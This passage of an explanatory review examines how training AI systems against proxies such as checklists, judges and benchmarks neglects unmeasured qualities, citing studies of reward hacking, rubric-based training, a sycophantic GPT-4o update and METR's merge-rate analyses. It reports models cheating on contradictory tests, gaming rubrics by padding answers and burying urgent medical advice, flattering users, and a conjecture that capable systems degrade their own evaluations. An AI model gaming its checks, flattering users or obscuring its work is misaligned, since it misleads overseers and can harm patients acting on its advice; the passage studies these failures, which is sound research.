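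Two of the harmful rewards left out a cost, and in both cases neglect of that cost grew with capability. One was the pandemic reward that ignored political cost. The other rewarded an agent for reducing the health risk of a simulated patient with diabetes but ignored the price of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, but at the prices Pan and colleagues used, the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits.

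Neglect didn't always grow with capability. In a flying game, the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points, so both rewards rose. Capability amplified whatever relationship already existed between the proxy and the true goal. All these agents were small networks trained from scratch on one task, so the results are weak evidence about modern language models.

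Recent studies of language models mostly measure how often they cheat. Rogero reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

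In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post from the coding company Cursor, Jain reports that smarter models are becoming more resourceful at exploiting coding benchmarks. An AI auditor judged that one Claude model had looked up 63% of its successful solutions on a benchmark instead of working them out. According to Rogero, the trend Jain reports didn't hold for GPT models. But METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend to Jain's, with smaller gaps for stronger models.

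Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between being able to exploit a score and being inclined to. In the training environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion had rates of 45% to 50%, which looks like a threshold of ability. But inclination can change while ability stays the same. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% by giving it stricter instructions.

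Training also seems to affect how inclined models are to take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took them in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share a base model, but R1-Zero went through much heavier reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions, so studies of capability also need to control for difficulty.

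Cheating rates are weak evidence about neglect, since a more capable model could cheat more often and still write clearer reports. Wang and Huang model capability as a larger effort budget. With square-root returns, a larger budget raises every quality but leaves the percentage loss unchanged. Researchers have tested neglect more directly by training models of different sizes against checklists.

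### The conjectured threshold

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system will put part of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Its principal could then be worse off with a more capable system. They call this a conjecture because it assumes that evaluations cover less as systems become more capable, which they consider plausible but not undeniable. Their argument for the threshold is also incomplete. They would still have to show that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation changes steadily with capability, which depends on functions whose form they leave open.

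## Do language models trained on checklists get worse at what the checklist omits?

Many questions, such as a patient's question to a doctor, have several good answers that no program can check the way unit tests check code. Developers increasingly score such answers with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, say rubrics are appealing because people can read why an answer scored well and developers can choose which qualities to reward. Rubrics also make it easier to test whether optimisation favours what an evaluation measures over what it omits, because researchers can see exactly what a checklist asks for and then measure something it omits.

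### How a checklist becomes a reward

Each training question comes with its own checklist. A second language model, the judge, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A checklist can also list faults, in which case the answer gains by avoiding them.

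In most of the experiments below, the model writes 8 or 16 answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average reward. The model sees the question but not the checklist, so it has to learn what checklists tend to ask for.

### Telling a lenient judge from an incomplete checklist

The reward can rise while answers get worse, either because the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet or because the checklist leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments designed to separate these two causes.

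They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions from RubricHub, a public collection of questions with checklists written by language models. In each field they ran the training twice and changed only the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

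The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in training. If the training judge credits an answer with meeting a criterion and the whole panel disagrees, the judge is probably wrong. The checklist is probably at fault if the panel's models prefer one answer when they have the checklist and the other when they don't.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured judge error as the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, or accepting a related point in place of the required one.

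The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test with checklists written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

A judge's mistakes can make training less effective even when the checklist is the same. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such mistakes in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model of about 4 billion parameters, on HealthBench, and in one run added a bonus for answers containing self-praise. Without the bonus, the model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4. With it, the score fell to 36.1. Bonuses for certain words or for phrases of blessing did less harm, and those models still finished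 slightly above their starting score.

### A warning sign that needs no judge

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the model in training. The model receives a question together with its checklist and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers when it sees only the question. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference per token (a word or piece of a word):

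gap = log-probability given the question − log-probability given the question and the checklist

The gap is normally negative because the model was given the checklist when it wrote the answers. As the gap approaches zero, the model increasingly writes as if it had the checklist even when it doesn't.

In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing around when the panel's reward peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising until the end. A developer without a panel could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

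But the gap can't reveal what the checklist omits, because its standard for a good answer is an answer written to satisfy the checklist. In medicine with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the checklist came to prefer the untrained model.

In the same measurements, the panel gave the untrained medical model's answers an average reward of 0.75 when the model could see the checklist. The model trained with the weak judge, answering without the checklist, never got above 0.38. The untrained model could therefore already do much of the task, and much of what training had to teach was what checklists require.

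### More complete but worse overall

The panel compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Because the judges came from the same panel, their ability to apply the checklist is unlikely to explain the reversal.

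The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives their average ratings for the 500 questions and for questions from HealthBench.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
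| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

These ratings fell for several qualities and for the answer as a whole, which supports the two stronger claims about neglect. Conciseness fell mostly because the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Unlike the writer in the ten-hour example, the trained model was not constrained by its limit. At roughly four characters per token, its average answer was still well below the 2,000-token maximum. Its answers became less concise because adding material directly reduces conciseness, so this case is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's substitutes.

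The checklists help to explain why adding material raised scores so much. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for these questions. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing it might say, which nobody can do. The trained model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6% before training, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

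The checklists as a whole gave accuracy and restraint little weight, and the checklist for a particular question omitted most of the possible faults, so the experiment mixes misweighting with omission. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a clearer case of misweighting in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. When they trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's chat questions, scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total reward rose, even though conciseness was on the checklists.

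Factual correctness fell on a scale that counts errors, from 7 for none that the judge can detect to 1 for five or more. A longer answer can therefore lose points even if each claim is as reliable as before. In 200 of the questions, followed through training, meeting more of the "include something" criteria was correlated with more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong. The model probably made more mistakes largely because it said more, but they still matter because a patient might act on any one of them.

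Judge error accounts for part of the harm. In medicine, one panel member's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge still credited some criteria wrongly, so the checklists alone can't explain even the smaller falls.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, a majority of the judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model on 407 of 718 questions (57%). Quality may have fallen less because the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues instead connect the weaker reversal with HealthBench's checklists, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults. That explanation is less likely, because the model didn't train on those checklists and these judges didn't have them.

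In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical experiment with the same base model and data but a different training judge. When GPT-5.4 judged without a checklist, it preferred the trained model to the untrained one only 10.6% of the time.

### How important advice gets buried

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but explains it differently. The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and then scored it on rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the weighted share of HealthBench's case-specific criteria that an answer meets. (This is separate from an evaluation's coverage of quality dimensions.) Appropriateness is scored with physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

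Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, averaged over three training runs, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In separate runs that tracked this decline, most of it came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Appropriateness also fell in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

In one case the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call emergency services.

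The researchers could see the incentive for this before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and measured how each edit changed the reward, which was on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Both changes are smaller than the 1.1 points gained by rephrasing an answer. So a model could leave out the key advice, name one more checklist item, and still get a higher reward.

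They also tested other explanations for the fall in appropriateness:

- **Length.** Halving the maximum answer length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't rule out length as a cause.
- **The evaluating judge.** GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A judge from the same family as the training judge also recorded a loss, but of 8 points instead of 28.
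- **The penalty for drifting from the original model.** A strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but rubric coverage then rose only to 28.4.
- **The data.** Another model learned by imitating answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by checklist score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's.

Choosing the highest-scoring of six answers also favours what the checklist measures, yet the model trained to imitate the chosen answers improved on both scores. The harm seems to require stronger optimisation, although the imitated answers may have been better to begin with.

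### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame checklists that leave important faults unspecified, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames adding up the points for separate items. Suppose a checklist gives 10 points for telling a patient to seek urgent care and 3 points for each of ten lesser items. An answer that gives the urgent advice and four lesser items scores 22 out of 40, but one that leaves out the urgent advice and includes eight lesser items scores 24. The urgent advice is on the checklist, but an answer can make up for leaving it out by including more of the lesser items.

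This is misweighting with no diminishing returns to limit it. As a remedy, the study tests grouping the criteria and awarding a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the urgent advice and the first answer's four lesser items form one group, worth 22 points, and the other six lesser items form another, worth 18. The first answer still scores 22. If the second answer includes all six items in the other group, it scores 18, and its two remaining items get no points.

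Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of what training had lost. The full method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each question's checklist as two to five paragraphs, each of which also describes a way to fail, such as delaying urgent care. Training with ProRubric gave an appropriateness score of 36.8 and rubric coverage of 35.0. Both were higher than with ordinary checklist training, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

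The reward-edit test suggests that grouping helps by making padding less rewarding. With the same criteria grouped, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward (−0.3 points instead of +7.3). Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.8 points, about as little as before. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed most groups, so losing one more criterion had little effect.

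In an experiment described in the study's appendix, the researchers tested the other explanation. They kept additive scoring but added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows how appropriate the answers were under each way of scoring.

| How the criteria become a reward | Original checklist | With the added criterion |
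|---|---|---|
| Judge each criterion and add the points | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Group the criteria, wording unchanged | 34.9 | not reported |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Give one overall score after reading the checklist | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the missing criterion gained 8.2 points and grouping the existing ones gained 8.9, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. Doing both helped more than doing either alone. Each of the two explanations seems to account for part of the loss, and these results don't favour one over the other. At least ten points of the loss remain after both changes.

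Neither test fully isolates one cause. The added criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. It also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, far more than an ordinary item. The single overall score lets the judge mark an answer down for faults that the checklist doesn't mention, so it may fill in omissions as well as change the scoring. ProRubric's descriptions of failure do the same, since the original criteria didn't forbid burying the advice or ordering needless tests. Only the grouping with unchanged wording isolates the scoring rule reasonably well.

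That grouping had much less effect in science, where a separate test scored answers on general criteria such as focus and fit to the user's situation. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points on that test, while grouping the original criteria, rewriting them one by one, or giving an overall score recovered at most 3.2. So the study's results support its claim about addition mainly in medicine and dialogue.

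Every run in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment had both missing criteria and additive scoring, so it can't separate their effects. They acknowledge that their evidence for the role of the checklists' content is correlational. Ryu and colleagues' remedy doesn't separate the two either. They combined the weighted checklist score with a second score, the share of sentences in the answer that are both necessary and factually correct. The trained model then beat the untrained one 68.0% of the time instead of 10.6%. This strongly suggests that something important was missing from the original reward. But they combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low, so the new reward also prevents completeness from making up for padding and errors.

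Changing the weights has given mixed results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate items to zero and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3. Xia and colleagues grouped criteria by type, such as factual reliability or communication style, and gave each type on a checklist an equal say in training. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, the average score late in training rose from 67.4 to 72.5. The two studies measured different things in different fields, so these results don't contradict each other. (Others vary the checklist during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), or repair it beforehand, as in *RubricArmor* (2026).)

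### Where the trained model did better

Training on checklists doesn't always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models in four fields and asked two AI judges to compare their answers with the untrained model's, without giving the judges a checklist. The percentages below leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The last column gives the change on the general criteria for focus and fit.

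| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, the trained model was better by every measure, and the researchers say they can't yet explain why. On dialogue, both judges preferred it, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly.

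In science the two judges almost completely disagreed. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 262 of 300 comparisons. When it judged redundancy separately, however, almost none of them passed, compared with more than a third of the untrained model's answers. It apparently judged the extra material worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. A researcher surveying a field might prefer the trained model's answers, while a student with one specific question might not.

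The results of the reward-edit test could partly explain why the fields differed. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward most in medicine, where appropriateness fell most. It didn't raise the reward in science, because the criteria required things like a correct derivation. But adding substantive, unrequested material raised the reward in every field, including writing, so the test results can't explain why writing improved. The science checklists were also much shorter than the others and included penalties, so the effect of the field can't be separated from the effect of the checklist.

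Standard benchmarks mostly showed gains as well. Ordinary checklist training raised Qwen3-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. Only MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell, from 65.2 to 62.6. Xia and colleagues' model also ended up well above the untrained one on all four of their benchmarks, although its Arena-Hard score declined from a peak of 70.8. In these experiments, conciseness declined more consistently than overall performance.

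### The limits of judging without a checklist

These experiments used small models. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and exploitation of the weak judge grew at a similar rate in all three sizes. But they report the comparison with and without the checklist only for the 7-billion-parameter model. Size could matter a good deal here, because a model that knows more medicine can add facts to an answer with less risk of error. Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run for each combination of model, field and judge, whereas the main results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come from three.

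AI models also did the judging. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with physicians and scientists on whether answers met individual criteria about as well as human experts typically agree with one another. That supports the panel's use of checklists, but it doesn't show that doctors would share its overall preferences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied HealthBench's physician-written criteria almost as well as the average physician (an agreement score of 0.62 against 0.65), but it did noticeably worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

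The overall quality rating is itself a proxy with its own weights. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the five qualities rated separately, conciseness and relevance, also penalise padding. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions, so their result doesn't show that the preference would hold under different ones.

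The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are stronger evidence, because people wrote them for another purpose and the model didn't train on them. But the size of the loss depended heavily on the judge. On the same criteria, appropriateness fell by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, 19 when GPT-5.6-luna was, and 8 when the judge was a model related to the training judge. None of these studies reports having doctors or patients compare whole answers from the trained and untrained models.

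## Do benchmarks steer AI laboratories away from unmeasured qualities?

In the checklist experiments, researchers trained small models against one score and could inspect what it left out. AI laboratories make larger choices, such as which data to collect, what to train for and which version to release, and they know that customers will compare the benchmark results. If the omission argument also applies to laboratories, qualities that benchmarks leave out should suffer when laboratories work to raise their benchmark scores.

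To confirm that optimising for a benchmark makes a laboratory neglect an unmeasured quality, a study needs evidence that the quality would have been better if the laboratory had cared less about the score. Much of the available evidence is weaker. It may show an unmeasured gap, where a model with a high score does badly on something the benchmark leaves out, but that gap may exist only because the omitted quality is hard to achieve. It may also show a failure to transfer, where a higher score brings no improvement in practical work.

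A close parallel comes from the 2010s, when some researchers began training translation and summarisation programs directly on the scores they had long used to evaluate them. These scores counted the words that a program's output shared with a reference text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recalls that this training led to text that scored well but wasn't fluent, and that later metrics, which compared meanings instead of words, greatly reduced the problem. Gehrmann also argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, so a measure built for comparing systems can easily become a training target.

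### A benchmark as a contract with a laboratory

Haupt and colleagues adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI benchmarks, replacing the school with a benchmark designer and the teacher with a laboratory. The benchmark consists of items, such as individual test questions. The designer publishes a single score that adds up performance on the items, y, using weights, v. An omitted item has a weight of zero.

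The laboratory chooses how much effort, a, to put into each of several activities. It can pretrain the model on more text, fine-tune it on more example answers, or do more reinforcement learning. A matrix A records how much each activity raises each item, so that

y = Aa + noise

The noise has covariance Σ, because two training runs with the same effort can turn out differently. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, so each further unit of an activity costs more than the last. The laboratory also dislikes risk, to a degree r, and maximises

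vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − ½r·vᵀΣv

The last term doesn't depend on effort. The laboratory therefore increases each activity until the score gained from a little more of it, Aᵀv, equals the extra cost, Ca. Its best effort is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv, and multiplying by A gives the expected performance:

expected y = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ

Haupt and colleagues call the matrix M item-level improvability. Each diagonal entry shows how far an item rises per unit of weight on that item. The other entries, which are spillovers, show how far an item rises per unit of weight on a different item. All changes are relative to a laboratory that ignores the benchmark.

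### When an omitted item rises or falls

Suppose there are two items and M = [[1, m], [m, 1]], with m between −1 and 1. If the benchmark scores only item 1, the weights are (1, 0) and expected performance is (1, m). Expected performance on item 2 therefore rises if m is positive, does not change if m is zero, and falls if m is negative.

To compare overall outcomes, suppose also that the items are equally valuable and there is no noise. The surplus in the table is the value of both changes minus the laboratory's costs.

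| m | Change in item 2 if only item 1 counts | Change in item 2 if both count | Surplus if only item 1 counts | Surplus if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

In every row, item 2 ends up one unit lower than it would if the benchmark counted both items, so it gets less than would be best. It declines only in the last two rows, and the last row is the only one where the benchmark leaves people worse off than having no benchmark.

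The sign of m depends on how the laboratory can raise its score. For example, a benchmark might measure whether a model's programs pass tests but not whether people can read the code. Suppose each unit of general training on good programs raises both qualities by 1, while each unit of drilling on test-like problems raises the pass rate by 1 and lowers readability by d. If the two activities require equal effort, with C the identity matrix, the laboratory does one unit of each, and readability changes by 1 − d. The code therefore becomes more readable if d = 0.5, even though the drilling does some harm, and less readable if d = 2.

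The value of m can be negative even if an activity does no harm. The two activities may be substitutes, like the teacher's tasks, because they need the same engineers and computers.

### The best weights

The designer wants the weights that give the largest surplus when people value the items according to a list w:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r·vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

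v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

Without noise, v* = w, so the benchmark should weight each item by its value. Noise lowers the weights, as it lowered the teacher's bonus. For a single item with improvability x, noise variance s and value w, the best weight is xw/(x + rs).

The formula also allows for proxies. Suppose people value only item 2, m = 0.5 and r = 1, and item 2 has a noise variance of 3 while item 1 has almost none. The best weights are then about 0.4 on item 1 and 0.2 on item 2. Most of the weight goes to an item nobody values for its own sake, because it more reliably encourages the work that improves both. As the noise in item 2 grows without limit, its weight falls to zero and the weight on item 1 approaches m. So a benchmark that omits the only thing people care about can still do good if the spillover, m, is positive. If m is negative, the weight on item 1 becomes a penalty, and having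 no benchmark is better, just as the school did better with no bonus.

In this model the laboratory cares only about its score and its costs. Real laboratories also have customers, who may notice faults that a benchmark does not measure. The main version assumes a single laboratory and effects proportional to effort, but Haupt and colleagues show that a rule of the same form holds when two laboratories compete.

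### What one set of benchmarks rewards

Haupt and colleagues then audited the questions in OLMES, a standard set of language model tests that includes school science, common sense, mathematics and exam questions from many subjects. They estimated each of the three influences on the best weights separately.

To estimate value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they would like AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model matched each test question with the five general work activities the question drew on most, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's. To estimate improvability, they measured how the chance of a correct answer changed with more pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in a family of models with 4 billion parameters, and converted the amounts of training into dollars. To estimate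 noise, they compared models with 410 million parameters that differed only in the random choices made during training.

They report four findings:

- **Workers' wishes.** Only 6% of the weight that linked questions to activities, on the automation measure, went to activities in which workers welcomed both automation and assistance. Between 27% and 29% went to valuable activities in which workers wanted little or no AI.
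- **Mathematics.** In a comparison of 317 questions, every one of the 52 mathematics questions ranked below some general-knowledge question when judged on both measures of workers' wishes.
- **Cost.** Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50% of the questions, reinforcement learning 35%, and pretraining 14%. The questions that pretraining improved most cheaply cost a median of 29 times more to improve than those suited to fine-tuning.
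- **Noise.** Results varied most between training runs on tests such as HellaSwag, whose wrong answers were designed to fool weak models. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag had about three times the noise of MMLU, the large set of examination questions.

From the third finding, Haupt and colleagues conclude that averaging all questions equally would steer laboratories towards whatever fine-tuning improves, and that a benchmark designed around incentives would reduce this distortion. Their formula doesn't support the second conclusion. Without noise, the best weights equal the values, however much the effort needed to improve each item differs. With noise, the formula gives relatively more weight to items that are easier to improve, which would steer laboratories further in the same direction. Doing more of the easy work is neglect only if it displaces more valuable work.

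The measure of value is also deliberately narrow. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out consumers, students, scientists, safety and long-run innovation. The value of a mathematics question depends on the activities the question resembles, not on what else improves when a model learns mathematics. Those other improvements could justify giving the question more weight, as the example with the noisy item showed.

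The audit identifies questions a designer might want to give less weight, but it can't show whether raising an OLMES score makes anything outside OLMES better or worse. It doesn't estimate the full matrix M, and it contains no evidence of any laboratory changing its plans. The models are also several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the leading laboratories.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

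OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It describes how the company trained a bad update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and why it decided to release it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

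OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably increased the sycophancy further.

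This part of the failure looks more like misweighting than omission, because the combined reward still responded to sycophancy, but too weakly. OpenAI's first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on the company's community forum, also points to an omission. OpenAI had focused on short-term feedback without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

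Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, ran safety checks, and offered the model to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update.

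OpenAI's launch evaluations left out sycophancy, which the company already considered important, and good results on other qualities outweighed the little evidence there was about it. The training is better evidence that optimisation causes neglect, since the evaluations didn't make the model sycophantic. The model became more sycophantic than the version it replaced, and OpenAI attributes part of the change to a new reward based on thumbs-up ratings. However, this was the company's early judgement, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

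The fault was also easy to notice. OpenAI studied early use and feedback, and within two days of completing the release concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A slower decline, or one that users enjoyed, could have lasted longer.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers a more systematic comparison, because many benchmarks grade code with automatic tests, while software projects also have maintainers who decide what to accept. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer reviews it and either merges it into the shared code or asks for changes. Maintainers care whether the code works, whether others can read it, and whether it comes with documentation and its own tests.

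In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, looking for five kinds of fault, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Fault | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
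| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last four faults, which the tests don't measure, were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, though four attempts are far too few to establish that passing is unrelated to them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do a whole task.

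METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with real maintainers, based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of the human one, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%.

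Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half the solutions that passed the tests. They rejected some because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem, which means the tests had also mismeasured what they were supposed to check. They rejected others for the style and quality of the code, which the tests don't measure.

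METR notes that the models had one attempt each and no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human developer usually would, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The study shows a gap that the benchmark doesn't measure, but it doesn't compare models trained harder for the benchmark with otherwise similar models trained less for it.

The trend is more relevant to neglect. From mid-2024 to late 2025, both test scores and merge rates rose, but merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the difference was reversed. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests, though a small check suggested that exceptions were rare.

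The blog Entropic Thoughts draws a stronger conclusion from METR's data. It found that a constant merge rate predicted the later results better than a rising line, and inferred that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. With so few models, the data can hardly distinguish a flat trend from a slow rise. Even a flat merge rate would mean that benchmark gains failed to transfer to the omitted qualities, not that those qualities declined.

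METR's breakdown of the rejections gives some evidence that laboratories don't simply neglect what benchmarks omit. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't reward. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as these two models, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Models from different laboratories can therefore score similarly but differ a good deal in qualities the benchmark doesn't measure, and at least one laboratory improved such a quality.

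The gap also remains on benchmarks with harder tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote the criteria for FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that in June 2026 the best model produced acceptable code only 13.4% of the time on the benchmark's hardest tasks. That figure isn't comparable with METR's, since a low score on hard tasks can reflect a lack of ability as much as a lack of incentive.

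### When a higher-scoring model disappeared

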